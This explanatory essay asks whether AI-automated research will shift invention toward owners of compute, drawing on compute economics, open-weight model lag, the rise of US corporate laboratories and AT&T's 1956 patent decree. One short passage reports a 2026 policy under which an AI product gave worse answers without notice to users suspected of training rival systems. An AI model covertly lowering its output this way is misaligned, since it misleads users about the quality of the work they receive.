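# Will automated research shift invention toward those who own computing power?

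## What the question asks and how compute enters research

Automated research is research in which AI systems do tasks that researchers used to do, from single steps such as checking a calculation to whole projects. Research has always needed people who know the field, and they are often scarce because they take years to train. If an AI system can do part of their work, its owner can run as many copies as the available machines allow. The scarce input may then become compute, the computing power used to train AI models, run them, or run experiments on them. A few companies train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. If discovery comes to depend on what those companies own, it could move to them or to the people they choose to serve.

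"Who invents?" combines four questions: who has the idea, who decides that the problem deserves the effort, who owns the means of working on it, and who owns the result. The means used to be a workshop or a laboratory and may now be chips and a model. People own the result through a patent or a contract, or by keeping it secret.

Economic history includes three familiar ways of dividing these roles. An independent inventor, who is not employed by a firm that owns the result, can fill all four alone. A corporate laboratory is a research department whose staff assign their inventions to the firm. There, an employee has the idea and the firm fills most of the other roles. A user innovator is a person or firm that invents something to use rather than sell, so the problem comes from the inventor's own work.

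Automated research allows more unusual combinations of these roles. A biologist with a subscription can choose the problem and keep the answer, while a model owned by one company supplies much of the idea and runs on chips owned by another. Companies that own models often rent their computing power too. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, mostly rents its compute from cloud companies and agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. A developer can also fill all four roles itself by setting an internal model, one that it uses but has not released, to work on a problem the developer has chosen. Ownership of the means of research can therefore become more concentrated even as more people choose the problems.

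### Three uses of compute

Making a model takes training compute. Running the model, which engineers call inference, takes additional compute for each attempt at a problem. Trials take experimental compute. For example, a machine-learning researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train test models to find out whether it works. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the three as separate inputs, any of which can run short while the others are plentiful.

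An AI company spends most of its research and development compute budget on experiments and other exploratory work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

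Most scientists who use AI work with far less computing power. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched the acknowledgements of more than five million AI-related papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that about 1% of the AI papers from 2024 credited a supercomputer. Their method misses roughly a third of such papers, but the share would be tiny even if they were counted. After controls for affiliation and earlier citations, papers that combined AI with supercomputing had a 16% chance of introducing a term that later work took up, against 5% for papers that used neither. Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that able and well-funded groups may get access to supercomputers first, so the figures don't show that compute caused the novelty.

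### Can compute replace researchers?

Economists often describe output from two inputs with the following formula, here applied to research:

Y = [aL^r + (1−a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, L is the quantity of researchers' work and K the quantity of compute. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of researchers. The exponent r, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can stand in for the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1−r). In words: if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a group that wants the most research for its money raises its ratio of compute to researchers by about s per cent. When s is above 1, compute replaces researchers easily. When s is below 1, each input is of little use without more of the other. (Cunningham and colleagues also write of elasticities, but mostly mean something else, the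 percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%.)

Suppose a group splits its spending evenly between researchers and compute, and the price of compute then falls tenfold while pay stays the same. The group shifts its budget until the last dollar spent on compute brings in as much research as the last dollar spent on people. Under the formula, this multiplies the ratio of compute spending to pay by 10^(s−1). With s = 2, the ratio goes from 1:1 to 10:1, and compute's share of spending rises from 50% to about 91%. With s = 0.5, the ratio falls to about 0.32:1, and compute's share drops to about 24%. In the second case, the group still buys about three times as much compute per researcher as before, but it spends less on compute because each unit costs a tenth as much.

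| Elasticity of substitution s | Compute per researcher after the price fall | Compute's share of spending | Output if compute grows 100-fold and staff stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 91% | 30 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 24% | 2 times |

The last column assumes equal weights (a = ½) and equal starting quantities of both inputs. Under these assumptions, if s = 0.5, adding compute can at most double what a fixed staff produces. If s = 2, research continues at a quarter of its former level even if every researcher leaves.

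The value of s probably varies across research. Compute that runs models can replace researchers by doing their tasks, while compute for experiments tends to make a good researcher more valuable. The value of s inside AI companies is still in dispute. In fields that depend on physical experiments, lab work can delay both people and machines.

Even if compute takes up a very large share of research spending, invention becomes concentrated only if a few owners hold the compute or the models and can refuse to sell, charge high prices, or keep the best for their own use. If anyone can rent chips and models at the going price, research budgets shift from salaries to machine time, but the same people still control them.

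Ownership of chips only partly meets that condition. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google and Meta together about a third. But the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's total, since much of what Google and Meta own serves cloud customers or ranks posts and advertisements. Developers' share may grow. In what Epoch AI offers as a naïve illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic begin with a joint share of 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. Chip production and finance would soon limit growth on that scale. Compute is already concentrated by country. Bianchini and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States had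 about 75% of global AI supercomputing power in April 2025, and China about 15%.

### Running cost falls, fixed cost rises

Running cost is the cost of each further attempt at a problem. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 in model use today would cost about $770 a year from now. For example, a score of 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question early in 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

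The rate varies a good deal. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for something new, until competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the kind of task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another.

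These numbers are prices for answering test questions with known answers. A research group also pays for failed attempts and for checking the successful ones, and those costs may fall more slowly. The 13-fold figure also applies only to a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* finds that running the newest models on the same kinds of test has cost as much as before, or more. An outsider can therefore save a great deal by settling for last year's capability, but saves little or nothing if competing requires this year's best.

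Fixed cost is the money somebody must spend once before any research can start, mainly on training the model. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the same group's later estimates, up to July 2026, which put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates imply that the cost about doubled each year, slightly slower than the earlier trend, though developers have disclosed little about their recent runs.

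Counting only the final training run also gives the lowest figure for a model's cost. Konwinski's mid-2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model, including exploratory work, in the billions. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. It also puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover service to customers as well as research, so they overstate what a pure research organisation would need, but they show the spending a newcomer has to compete with when buying chips. Anthropic's stock-market filing also sets out plans for its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

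In standard economics, markets with high fixed costs and low running costs tend to have few sellers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) applies this reasoning to the large models that developers sell for general use. A developer pays for training once and can then answer each further query for almost nothing, so the largest seller has the lowest average cost. One model also serves many industries, which spreads the training cost further. According to figures the paper uses, a single firm, Nvidia, supplied 92% of the graphics processors on which most models run. Korinek and Vipra add a mechanism that older industries lacked, in which a company with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster and extend its lead.

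Yet the market they observed in September 2024 was fiercely competitive. Fourteen companies had matched the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Later evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models using a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026, four companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were within 25 points of each other, a gap so small that voters prefer the leader's answer only about 53% of the time. But Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to the filing described in Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Competition among four close rivals gives researchers who buy access good protection against high prices, but it doesn't help them if all four companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

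Followers also face a lower fixed cost than leaders. Epoch AI notes that most of the money goes on finding out what works, so a competitor who learns this from the leaders could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. This is one reason outsiders are not further behind.

### Access lag

Access lag is the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to use it. The first part is the weeks or months that the developer keeps a model internal before selling access to it. The second is the further time before an equally good open-weight model appears, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A seller can withdraw subscription access, but people who download a model can keep using it without any seller seeing what they do with it.

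Analysts can measure the second part fairly well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

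Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's index put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Public tests may also understate the gap. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared them with private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found the gap almost twice as large on the private ones. If that still holds, Raschka's estimate of three months should be closer to six. The post also warns that some companies that host open models for testers run them badly, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

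The first part of the lag, before a closed model goes on sale, is mostly hidden from outsiders. Raschka counts from the day of sale and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Every published figure for the open-weight gap is therefore a lower bound on how far an outsider with a downloaded model trails a researcher inside a frontier company.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the kind of research. Once someone has solved an open problem, a latecomer with an equally good model can no longer be the one to solve it. If the valuable problems are well known and the newest model can work through them quickly, its owner can solve most of them before others catch up. Where problems are plentiful, or where only people in a particular trade or laboratory know about them, the owner has no such advantage, and a 13-fold fall in running cost brings in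 people who could not have afforded to try.

Terms of access matter as well as timing. Konwinski, who campaigns for a well-funded public research commons, describes a 2026 Anthropic policy that allowed its product to give worse answers, without notice, to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. The episode shows that a seller of model access can influence which problems its customers work on.

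### Six questions for each case

Prices, shares of compute and lags in days describe the conditions for a shift. Whether one has taken place in a given field depends on the answers to these questions:

- What was the scarce input? It may be trained people, equipment, data, compute, or one particular model.
- Who owned it?
- What did it cost an outsider to take part? The cost includes money, the access lag, and any conditions the owner attached.
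- Who chose the problems? The answer affects research breadth, meaning how widely research is spread over topics and methods.
- Who kept the results, and could they stop others from using them?
- Who could check the results, and did checking require the same scarce input as producing them?

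## Independent inventors and the first corporate laboratories in the United States

Individuals owned nearly all new American patents in 1870, but by 1950 they received slightly less than half. In between, large companies built research laboratories, staffed them with scientists and engineers, and began requiring employees to sign over their inventions. Research was also becoming more expensive, so the period offers a test of whether invention moves to those who can pay for the equipment.

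The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave two accounts of where innovation comes from. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), he credited it mainly to entrepreneurs who borrowed money, founded new firms and displaced established ones. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he thought that large companies had made innovation a routine job for trained specialists, leaving the individual entrepreneur with little to do. Economic historians have since tried to work out which account fits which periods of American history.

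### The market for patents

A nineteenth-century American inventor could make a living without a factory or an employer, because patents were cheap to get and fairly easy to sell. From 1861, the fees came to $35 for 17 years of protection. Until 1852, a British patent covering England alone had cost more than £100. American examiners also checked that an invention was new before granting a patent, so buyers had some assurance about what they were buying. In *Institutions and Technological Innovation during Early Economic Growth* (2004), Khan and Sokoloff studied the careers of celebrated inventors and argued that these rules opened invention to people without wealth and encouraged trade in new technology.

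Patent agents and lawyers handled much of the trade in patents. *Inventive Activity and the Market for Technology in the United States, 1840-1920* (Lamoreaux and Sokoloff, 1999) traces the growth of this trade. Agents drew up inventors' applications, knew what different manufacturers wanted, and could introduce inventors to them. An inventor could assign a patent, which means transferring ownership, or license it, which means keeping ownership and charging others to use it. Either way, the inventor could go back to inventing while someone else paid for the factory.

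According to Invention & Technology's *How Did The Heroic Inventors Do It?*, Thomas Edison, Nikola Tesla, Elmer Sperry and Lee de Forest made their living by inventing, and for much of their lives had no salaried post. They worked across several fields and chose their own problems, as long as somebody would pay for the solution. All four contributed to the electrical industry, which by 1900 had absorbed more capital than any other industry based on inventions of the previous fifty years. An industry can evidently need huge sums for power stations and cables even when the inventions behind it come from people with a workshop and a few assistants.

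Companies bought inventions and saw little reason to employ inventors. In 1885, the head of the patent department at American Bell, then the parent of the telephone company AT&T, wrote to his managers that keeping "an establishment of professional inventors" would never pay. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, quote the letter as typical of its time. Attitudes began to change only in the early twentieth century.

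### What the first laboratories did

German dye makers such as BASF and Hoechst had research laboratories in the 1870s and 1880s. General Electric opened the first well-known American one in 1900, with no direct connection to Edison's own laboratory. DuPont followed within a few years, and AT&T set up a research branch in 1911. The First World War then cut American manufacturers off from German chemicals and dyes, and many more companies decided they needed their own scientists. By the 1920s, companies commonly required employees to assign all their patents to the firm.

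AT&T's long-distance line from New York to San Francisco shows what a corporate laboratory could add to an independent inventor's work. The line needed an amplifier, and De Forest had invented a vacuum tube that amplified weakly and unreliably. AT&T bought the telephone rights in 1913, and its physicists worked out that the tube needed a much better vacuum. The company also had the pumps to produce one and a telephone network to test the improved tube on. The line opened in 1915. At General Electric, William Coolidge and a team of assistants similarly spent years turning brittle tungsten into wire for lamp filaments. Wallace Carothers's group at DuPont made nylon in 1935, and the company needed several more years of chemistry and engineering to produce it on a commercial scale.

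*The Reorganization of Inventive Activity in the United States* (Lamoreaux, Sokoloff and Sutthiphisal, 2009) describes other advantages of a firm with a laboratory. Its researchers could learn from the factory and the sales department, as outsiders rarely could. Employing inventors also avoids a problem in selling ideas. A buyer wants to know what an idea is worth before paying, but an inventor who explains it fully risks losing it. Running a laboratory also brought difficulties, because managers had to find out what their researchers had discovered, reward them without discouraging cooperation, and deal with scientists who preferred publishing to improving the firm's products.

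Early corporate laboratories spent much of their time judging other people's inventions. When Standard Oil of New Jersey founded its first research department at the end of the First World War, it expected most new ideas to come from outside, and the department's main job was to find them, test them and develop the good ones. Even DuPont relied heavily on outsiders. In a 1962 study of 25 major products and processes that DuPont introduced between 1920 and 1950, Willard Mueller credited the company's own staff with the basic invention in fewer than half. Testing an invention had begun to require expensive equipment, though an individual could often still make one without it.

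### How quickly individuals lost their share

Patent records give a rough measure of the shift. Lamoreaux and colleagues drew random samples from four periods, 8,242 patents in all, and looked up each new owner in city directories, financial manuals and surveys of industrial laboratories. The table shows the percentage of patents each kind of owner held on the day of issue. Large companies are those with assets of at least $10 million.

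| Years | Inventor kept it | Another individual | Large company with a laboratory | Large company without one | Smaller or unlisted company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–71 | 83.9 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 1890–91 | 70.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 13.0 |
| 1910–11 | 69.2 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 16.3 |
| 1928–29 | 43.9 | 7.2 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 28.5 |

Individuals still owned 51% of new patents in 1928–29, about three times as many as large companies with laboratories. Using his own patent data, Nicholas (2010) similarly found in *The Role of Independent Invention in U.S. Technological Development, 1880–1930* that independents accounted for over half of patents by 1930 and received more than three times as many as firms with research and development. According to Hintz's *The Post-Heroic Generation*, individuals' patents outnumbered companies' until 1933 and still made up 46.5% of the total in 1950.

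If these counts are comparable, the individuals' share fell by 29 percentage points between 1910–11 and 1928–29, then by fewer than five over the next two decades. Smaller companies gained much of the share that individuals lost in the first period. Many of these companies were formed around an invention. The share of patents going to firms in which the inventor was an owner, officer or director rose from 4% to 9%, and two thirds of those patents went to firms too small to be covered in the financial manuals.

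Ownership at the time of issue is an imperfect guide to who did the inventing. In the nineteenth century, patents assigned to companies often came from outsiders who had sold them. Even in 1928–29, 37% of the patents assigned to large companies with laboratories came from inventors living in states where the company had no laboratory. Some employees, on the other hand, kept their patents. Patent counts also miss inventions that were never patented, such as a machinist's improvement to a tool for his own use.

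### How good the independents' inventions were

Lamoreaux and colleagues checked whether individuals had kept their numbers up by patenting trivial things. They looked at whether patents granted between 1975 and 2002 cited the ones in their sample. These later patents cited 36% of the 1928–29 patents that inventors had kept, compared with 25% of those assigned to large companies with laboratories and 32% of those assigned to companies not listed in the financial manuals. Among company patents, the researchers found no significant difference between large and small firms, or between firms with and without laboratories, in regressions that controlled for region and technology.

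Counting citations from fifty years later is an odd way to measure a patent's importance. De Forest's vacuum-tube patents were very important in the 1910s but received no such citations, because transistors had replaced the tubes. Large companies also patented a lot of minor work. AT&T patented nearly everything its employees devised, partly for morale and partly to block competitors. This lowers its average citations per patent, but the lower average is not good evidence about its best research. Another measure, the number of separate claims in each patent, is higher for large firms but not for firms with laboratories, and may mostly reflect the skill of the firms' lawyers.

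Nicholas also used historical citations and concluded that independent inventors supplied high-quality inventions to buyers across the country, and that some of the most significant came from people near large cities. Firms kept buying these inventions while they built up their own research. In an earlier study of 69 large firms in the 1920s, described by Lamoreaux and colleagues, he found that a quarter of the firms' patents came from inventors who lived too far from the firms' laboratories to commute. Later patents cited these inventors' work more often than that of inventors who lived nearby.

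Hartog and colleagues view the laboratories more favourably. They digitised about 1.6 million patents and linked the inventors to census records and the owners to laboratory surveys. They counted a patent as novel if it combined technology classes that no earlier patent had combined. The share of novel patents fell for decades, then rose steeply from about 1920. Laboratories produced a disproportionate share of the most radical new combinations, especially when a team filed the patent.

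These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the measures and periods differ. A new combination of classes shows that an invention was unusual when it appeared, while a citation fifty years later shows that somebody still found it relevant. The samples of Lamoreaux, Sokoloff and Sutthiphisal stop in 1929, when 14% of the patents of large companies with laboratories named more than one inventor, against 10% for unlisted companies, a difference that was not statistically significant. The longer series runs to 1945, and firms and laboratories account for almost all the growth in teamwork after 1920. Laboratories probably had no clear lead in quality in the 1920s but were developing one.

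### Counting important inventions

John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman traced the origins of major twentieth-century inventions in *The Sources of Invention* (1958), writing histories of them. Of 61 inventions, they credited more than half, including the jet engine, xerography and the zip fastener, to individuals. They credited others, including nylon and the transistor, to company laboratories. Their count became a standard argument against Schumpeter's later account.

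The Jewkes study is weaker evidence than the patent samples. Jewkes and his co-authors had no list of all important inventions to draw from and chose the inventions themselves, so the proportions depend on which ones they thought important. The study also counts each invention once, whatever its economic value. It counts university scientists who were free to follow their own ideas as individuals, so insulin and penicillin are classed as individual inventions even though the people behind them had institutional laboratories. It also credits the person who had the original idea and leaves out whoever made it work. The jet engine, for example, needed years of government and company money after Frank Whittle's first patent.

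Crediting each invention to a single source is questionable. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), a study of patent law, describes the lone genius as largely a myth. Edison's contribution to the light bulb, for example, was a better filament, made of bamboo, for a lamp others had developed. If most inventions have several contributors, a count by source depends partly on how the historian chooses among them. Still, the large share credited to individuals shows that corporate laboratories were not the only source of important ideas.

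*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Singh and Fleming, 2010) examines more than half a million modern patents, rather than hand-picked examples, and treats the most heavily cited as breakthroughs. It found that people working alone, especially those with no organisation behind them, produced fewer breakthroughs and more very poor inventions than collaborators did. This contradicts earlier researchers' assumption that whatever makes breakthroughs more likely also makes failures more likely. Part of the explanation is that collaborators discard more bad ideas and have more knowledge to combine.

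Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021) argue in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* that the advantage of teams over lone inventors depends on whether an invention can be split into parts for different people to work on. The advantage is smaller when one person needs to keep the whole design in mind.

Neither result settles what happened before 1930. Inventors who worked alone were not necessarily independent, since 86% of the patents that large companies with laboratories acquired in 1928–29 named only one inventor. By the late twentieth century, most talented inventors had jobs in organisations, so those still working alone may have been less able than their predecessors. The modern disadvantage of lone inventors could therefore be partly a result of the shift to companies rather than its cause.

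### Why companies took over

Equipment costs don't seem to have decided who could invent, although the products for which laboratories are famous needed a lot of equipment. If costs had been decisive, individuals should have disappeared first from the advanced industries of the day, such as chemicals and electrical machinery. In 1928–29 they still owned about 41% of new patents in these fields, against 25% for large companies with laboratories. (A narrower definition of the advanced fields gives 41% and 31%.) Large companies already specialised in advanced technology in 1910–11, when few of them had a laboratory. They seem to have built laboratories partly because of the businesses they were in, so their specialisation can't have been simply a result of the laboratories.

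There is better evidence that training mattered, at least for the decades after 1920. Hartog and colleagues compared how recent the newest technology was in patents by inventors of different ages, up to 35. Age made no detectable difference among inventors born between 1840 and 1879, but among those born between 1900 and 1919, each additional year of age was associated with technology about a quarter of a year newer. This suggests that it was taking longer to learn enough to work with the latest methods. Schooling also affected who got the chance to invent. *The Rise of American Ingenuity* (Akcigit, Grigsby and Nicholas, 2017) reports that sons of richer fathers were more likely to become inventors. The link disappears among people with the same education, so family money apparently mattered because it paid for schooling.

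Long training makes people specialise, and specialists need one another, though an engineer can still work as a consultant instead of taking a job. In the nineteenth century, inventors who worked together were often relatives. Firms later teamed up strangers with complementary skills and kept them together from one project to the next. Women and immigrants found this new system harder to enter and made up a much smaller part of it than of the old one.

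Companies' wish to control patents explains much of the change in ownership. A company that holds every patent around a product can keep competitors out, whether or not it uses the inventions. Leonard Reich, a historian of General Electric and AT&T, put this motive at the centre of early industrial research. But a company can also gain control by buying patents, and large companies did so throughout the period. The motive therefore explains why companies owned more inventions better than it explains why they made more. Because of these purchases, the fall in individuals' share of patents also overstates how far invention had moved to companies.

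Finance is the most convincing explanation for what happened after 1929, because two regions can be compared. The Middle Atlantic states and the East North Central states (the region around Cleveland, Detroit and Chicago) each produced about a third of American patents in the late 1920s. In the Middle Atlantic, large companies obtained 32.5% of the region's patents and unlisted companies 19.5%. In the East North Central, large companies obtained 19.7% and unlisted companies 27.5%. New firms there relied on local investors, who could hope to sell their shares later on a regional stock exchange. The New York Stock Exchange was closed to nearly all such firms, and in 1928 it accepted 16 of 571 applications.

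Lamoreaux and colleagues studied the effects of the Great Depression by following firms from the 1929 edition of a financial manual to the 1935 edition. They found that small firms were significantly more likely than large ones to have gone bankrupt, been reorganised or dropped out of the manual. Firms in the East North Central region also did worse than Middle Atlantic firms of similar size, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Large companies had little reason to build new factories, and many spent on research instead. They and others opened 590 laboratories between 1929 and 1936, and research employment grew nearly fivefold from 1927 to 1940. Wartime procurement favoured the same companies. Meanwhile, the new securities regulator imposed New York's listing standards on the regional exchanges, which never recovered their role in financing new firms.

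The comparison leaves out the smallest firms, which the manual never covered. The Depression cannot explain why companies overtook individuals in 1933, because patents take several years to grant and most of the inventions concerned dated from before the crash or soon after it. By then the individuals' share had been falling steeply for two decades. The Depression mainly affected the balance between small and large companies.

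Lamoreaux and Sokoloff's *The Decline of the Independent Inventor* (2005) followed successive generations of highly productive inventors and found that later generations were more likely to stay with one firm for a long time. In the Northeast this usually meant a job in a large company, while inventors in the Midwest more often became partners in firms that bore their own names. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff attribute the change to the rising cost of both training and development. Inventors needed a reputation to attract backers, but it had become hard to earn one without backing. Highly productive inventors became rarer relative to the population, and patents per person fell. So even where large companies did not dominate, people needed capital to begin a career as an inventor.

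All this supports a limited version of the capital-cost explanation. In the 1920s an independent inventor could still make a first-rate invention, even in an advanced field, and could usually find a buyer or a local investor. Paying to develop the invention was harder, and so was surviving the 1930s, when outside money had dried up. Companies with cash could keep their researchers through that decade, while a small firm that lost its backers usually had to stop.

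Schumpeter's 1942 account describes the United States of that time reasonably well, but he mistook a pattern that owed a great deal to a financial crisis for a general law of technology. The patterns in his two accounts may also alternate. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Technology-Driven Market Concentration through Idea Allocation*, examined American patents from the 1980s onward and found that new firms produce a larger share in periods of breakthroughs, and established firms a larger share in quieter times. They reason that companies find it hard to combine radically new ideas with the technology they already use. The 1920s don't fit this pattern neatly, since unusual inventions and corporate laboratories increased together.

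Independent inventors kept working through the era of corporate laboratories, including the decades when AT&T's Bell Labs was most productive. Samuel Ruben, whose batteries became Duracell, preferred to license his patents to manufacturers and consult for them. Hintz's *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D* describes how Ruben's main licensee, the P.R. Mallory Company, also ran its own research. Ruben could work outside Mallory's laboratory because he owned the patents that Mallory needed.

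## Bell Labs and the 1956 order to license its patents

Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and the solar cell, belonged to AT&T, a telephone monopoly. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studied how other inventors used the patents and found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

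### Research paid for by telephone subscribers

In the mid-1950s, AT&T's operating companies owned or controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. They bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which relied on Bell Labs for its technology. In a longer working version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) explain that this arrangement was good for research because regulators allowed AT&T a set return on its capital and let it charge rates that covered its costs, so it had little to gain by cutting the laboratory's budget. The staff of Bell Labs grew with the telephone business, from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965.

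When AT&T founded Bell Labs in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with electrical communication. Managers therefore paid for basic research in many fields, and the first head of research listed physiology and meteorology among them. Wartime work on radar and military communications took the laboratory further from telephones. By 1956, about 58% of AT&T's patents had their most likely use in industries where the company did no business.

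A federal investigation in 1934 found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them. Other companies could buy licences, usually for 1–6% of the product's selling price. They paid less if they let AT&T use their own patents in return, but new firms seldom had any to offer. The government also accused AT&T of refusing to license its patents to some competitors.

### What the settlement required

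The Department of Justice sued AT&T in January 1949. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents at reasonable royalties. The Department of Defense, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied to keep the companies together. In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents as a concession. The case ended on January 24, 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order.

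The decree let AT&T keep Western Electric but barred it from every business except telecommunications. AT&T had to license all patents issued before the decree to any applicant without royalties, and later patents at reasonable rates. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse did not get them because they already exchanged patents with AT&T. A congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit" because the equipment monopoly had survived it.

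### How much others built on the patents

Inventors had to cite the earlier patents they built on, even if they could use them for free. Watzinger and colleagues therefore measured follow-on invention by counting citations from other companies. They compared 4,533 Bell patents, all published before the lawsuit, with 70,180 patents from other owners. Each comparison patent matched a Bell patent in publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949.

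Citations to Bell patents and to the comparison patents kept pace until 1954. Bell patents received more from 1955, after AT&T had offered the licences, and the gap closed in 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over those six years, other companies cited Bell patents 17% more than expected from the comparison patents. The absolute effect is small, at one additional citation a year for every 50 patents, or about 940 over the six years if all 7,820 patents gained equally. Watzinger and colleagues value the resulting patents at up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars, but that assumes nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

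Newcomers accounted for about 70% of the increase in citations to Bell patents, though they made only a third of all citations to those patents. These were individuals and firms that had filed their first patent within the past ten years and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. They cited Bell patents 32% more than expected. For everyone else the increase was 6%, which is not statistically significant.

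A general boom in electronics probably doesn't explain the increase in citations to Bell's patents. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and the telephone company ITT already had access to the patents through earlier agreements, and they didn't cite them more after the decree. The departure of prominent researchers in the 1950s, including William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor and left to found a semiconductor company, doesn't explain the increase either. Former Bell inventors and their collaborators cited Bell patents less after the decree, while unrelated inventors cited them more.

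Free licensing did little visible harm to Bell Labs. AT&T built somewhat less on its own older patents, but this decline was smaller than the increase in other companies' use of them. Its total patenting grew almost as fast as one would expect from other companies in the same fields, and it moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business still open to it. However, AT&T was unusually secure because subscribers still paid for the laboratory and the company could still charge for new patents. A firm that had to recover its research costs in a competitive market might well have cut back.

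Watzinger and colleagues also counted all new patents in narrow fields where AT&T had to license at least one invention. From 1955 to 1960, applications in those fields were about 25% above the level expected from the trend in neighbouring fields, and the gap kept widening after the Bell patents expired. This evidence is weaker than the citation counts because the fields with Bell patents already had much more patenting, and they began to rise above the trend in 1953, before AT&T offered free licences.

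### The transistor

AT&T's earlier decision to license the transistor may explain part of that head start. Its managers were reluctant to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices while the antitrust case was pending. In April 1952 they held a nine-day symposium, including a tour of a transistor factory, for 40 companies. Afterwards, 30 companies took a licence on standard terms, paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties.

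From 1953, other companies cited the patents of the transistor's inventors and their collaborators 52% more than expected from comparison patents. The estimate is imprecise, and ordinary patents that make a fair comparison for the transistor are hard to find. The timing is more informative. Citations did not rise much further in 1956, when the royalty fell from 2% to zero, so being able to get a licence on known terms seems to have mattered more than the price.

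Technical help probably mattered too. Under the decree, foreign companies could use the patents for free but received no technical help, and the effect on their citations was smaller.

### Why telephone equipment had to wait until 1984

Almost none of the additional citations came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A competitor could now use Western Electric's technology but had hardly anyone to sell to, because AT&T's operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones to their lines. AT&T controlled no customers in other industries, and the decree kept it from entering them. AT&T's own telecommunications patenting showed no sign of slowing, so a shortage of ideas doesn't explain the difference.

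The government sued again in 1974, and this time the settlement broke up the company. On January 1, 1984, AT&T's local telephone companies became seven independent regional companies. They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. They soon bought more equipment from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

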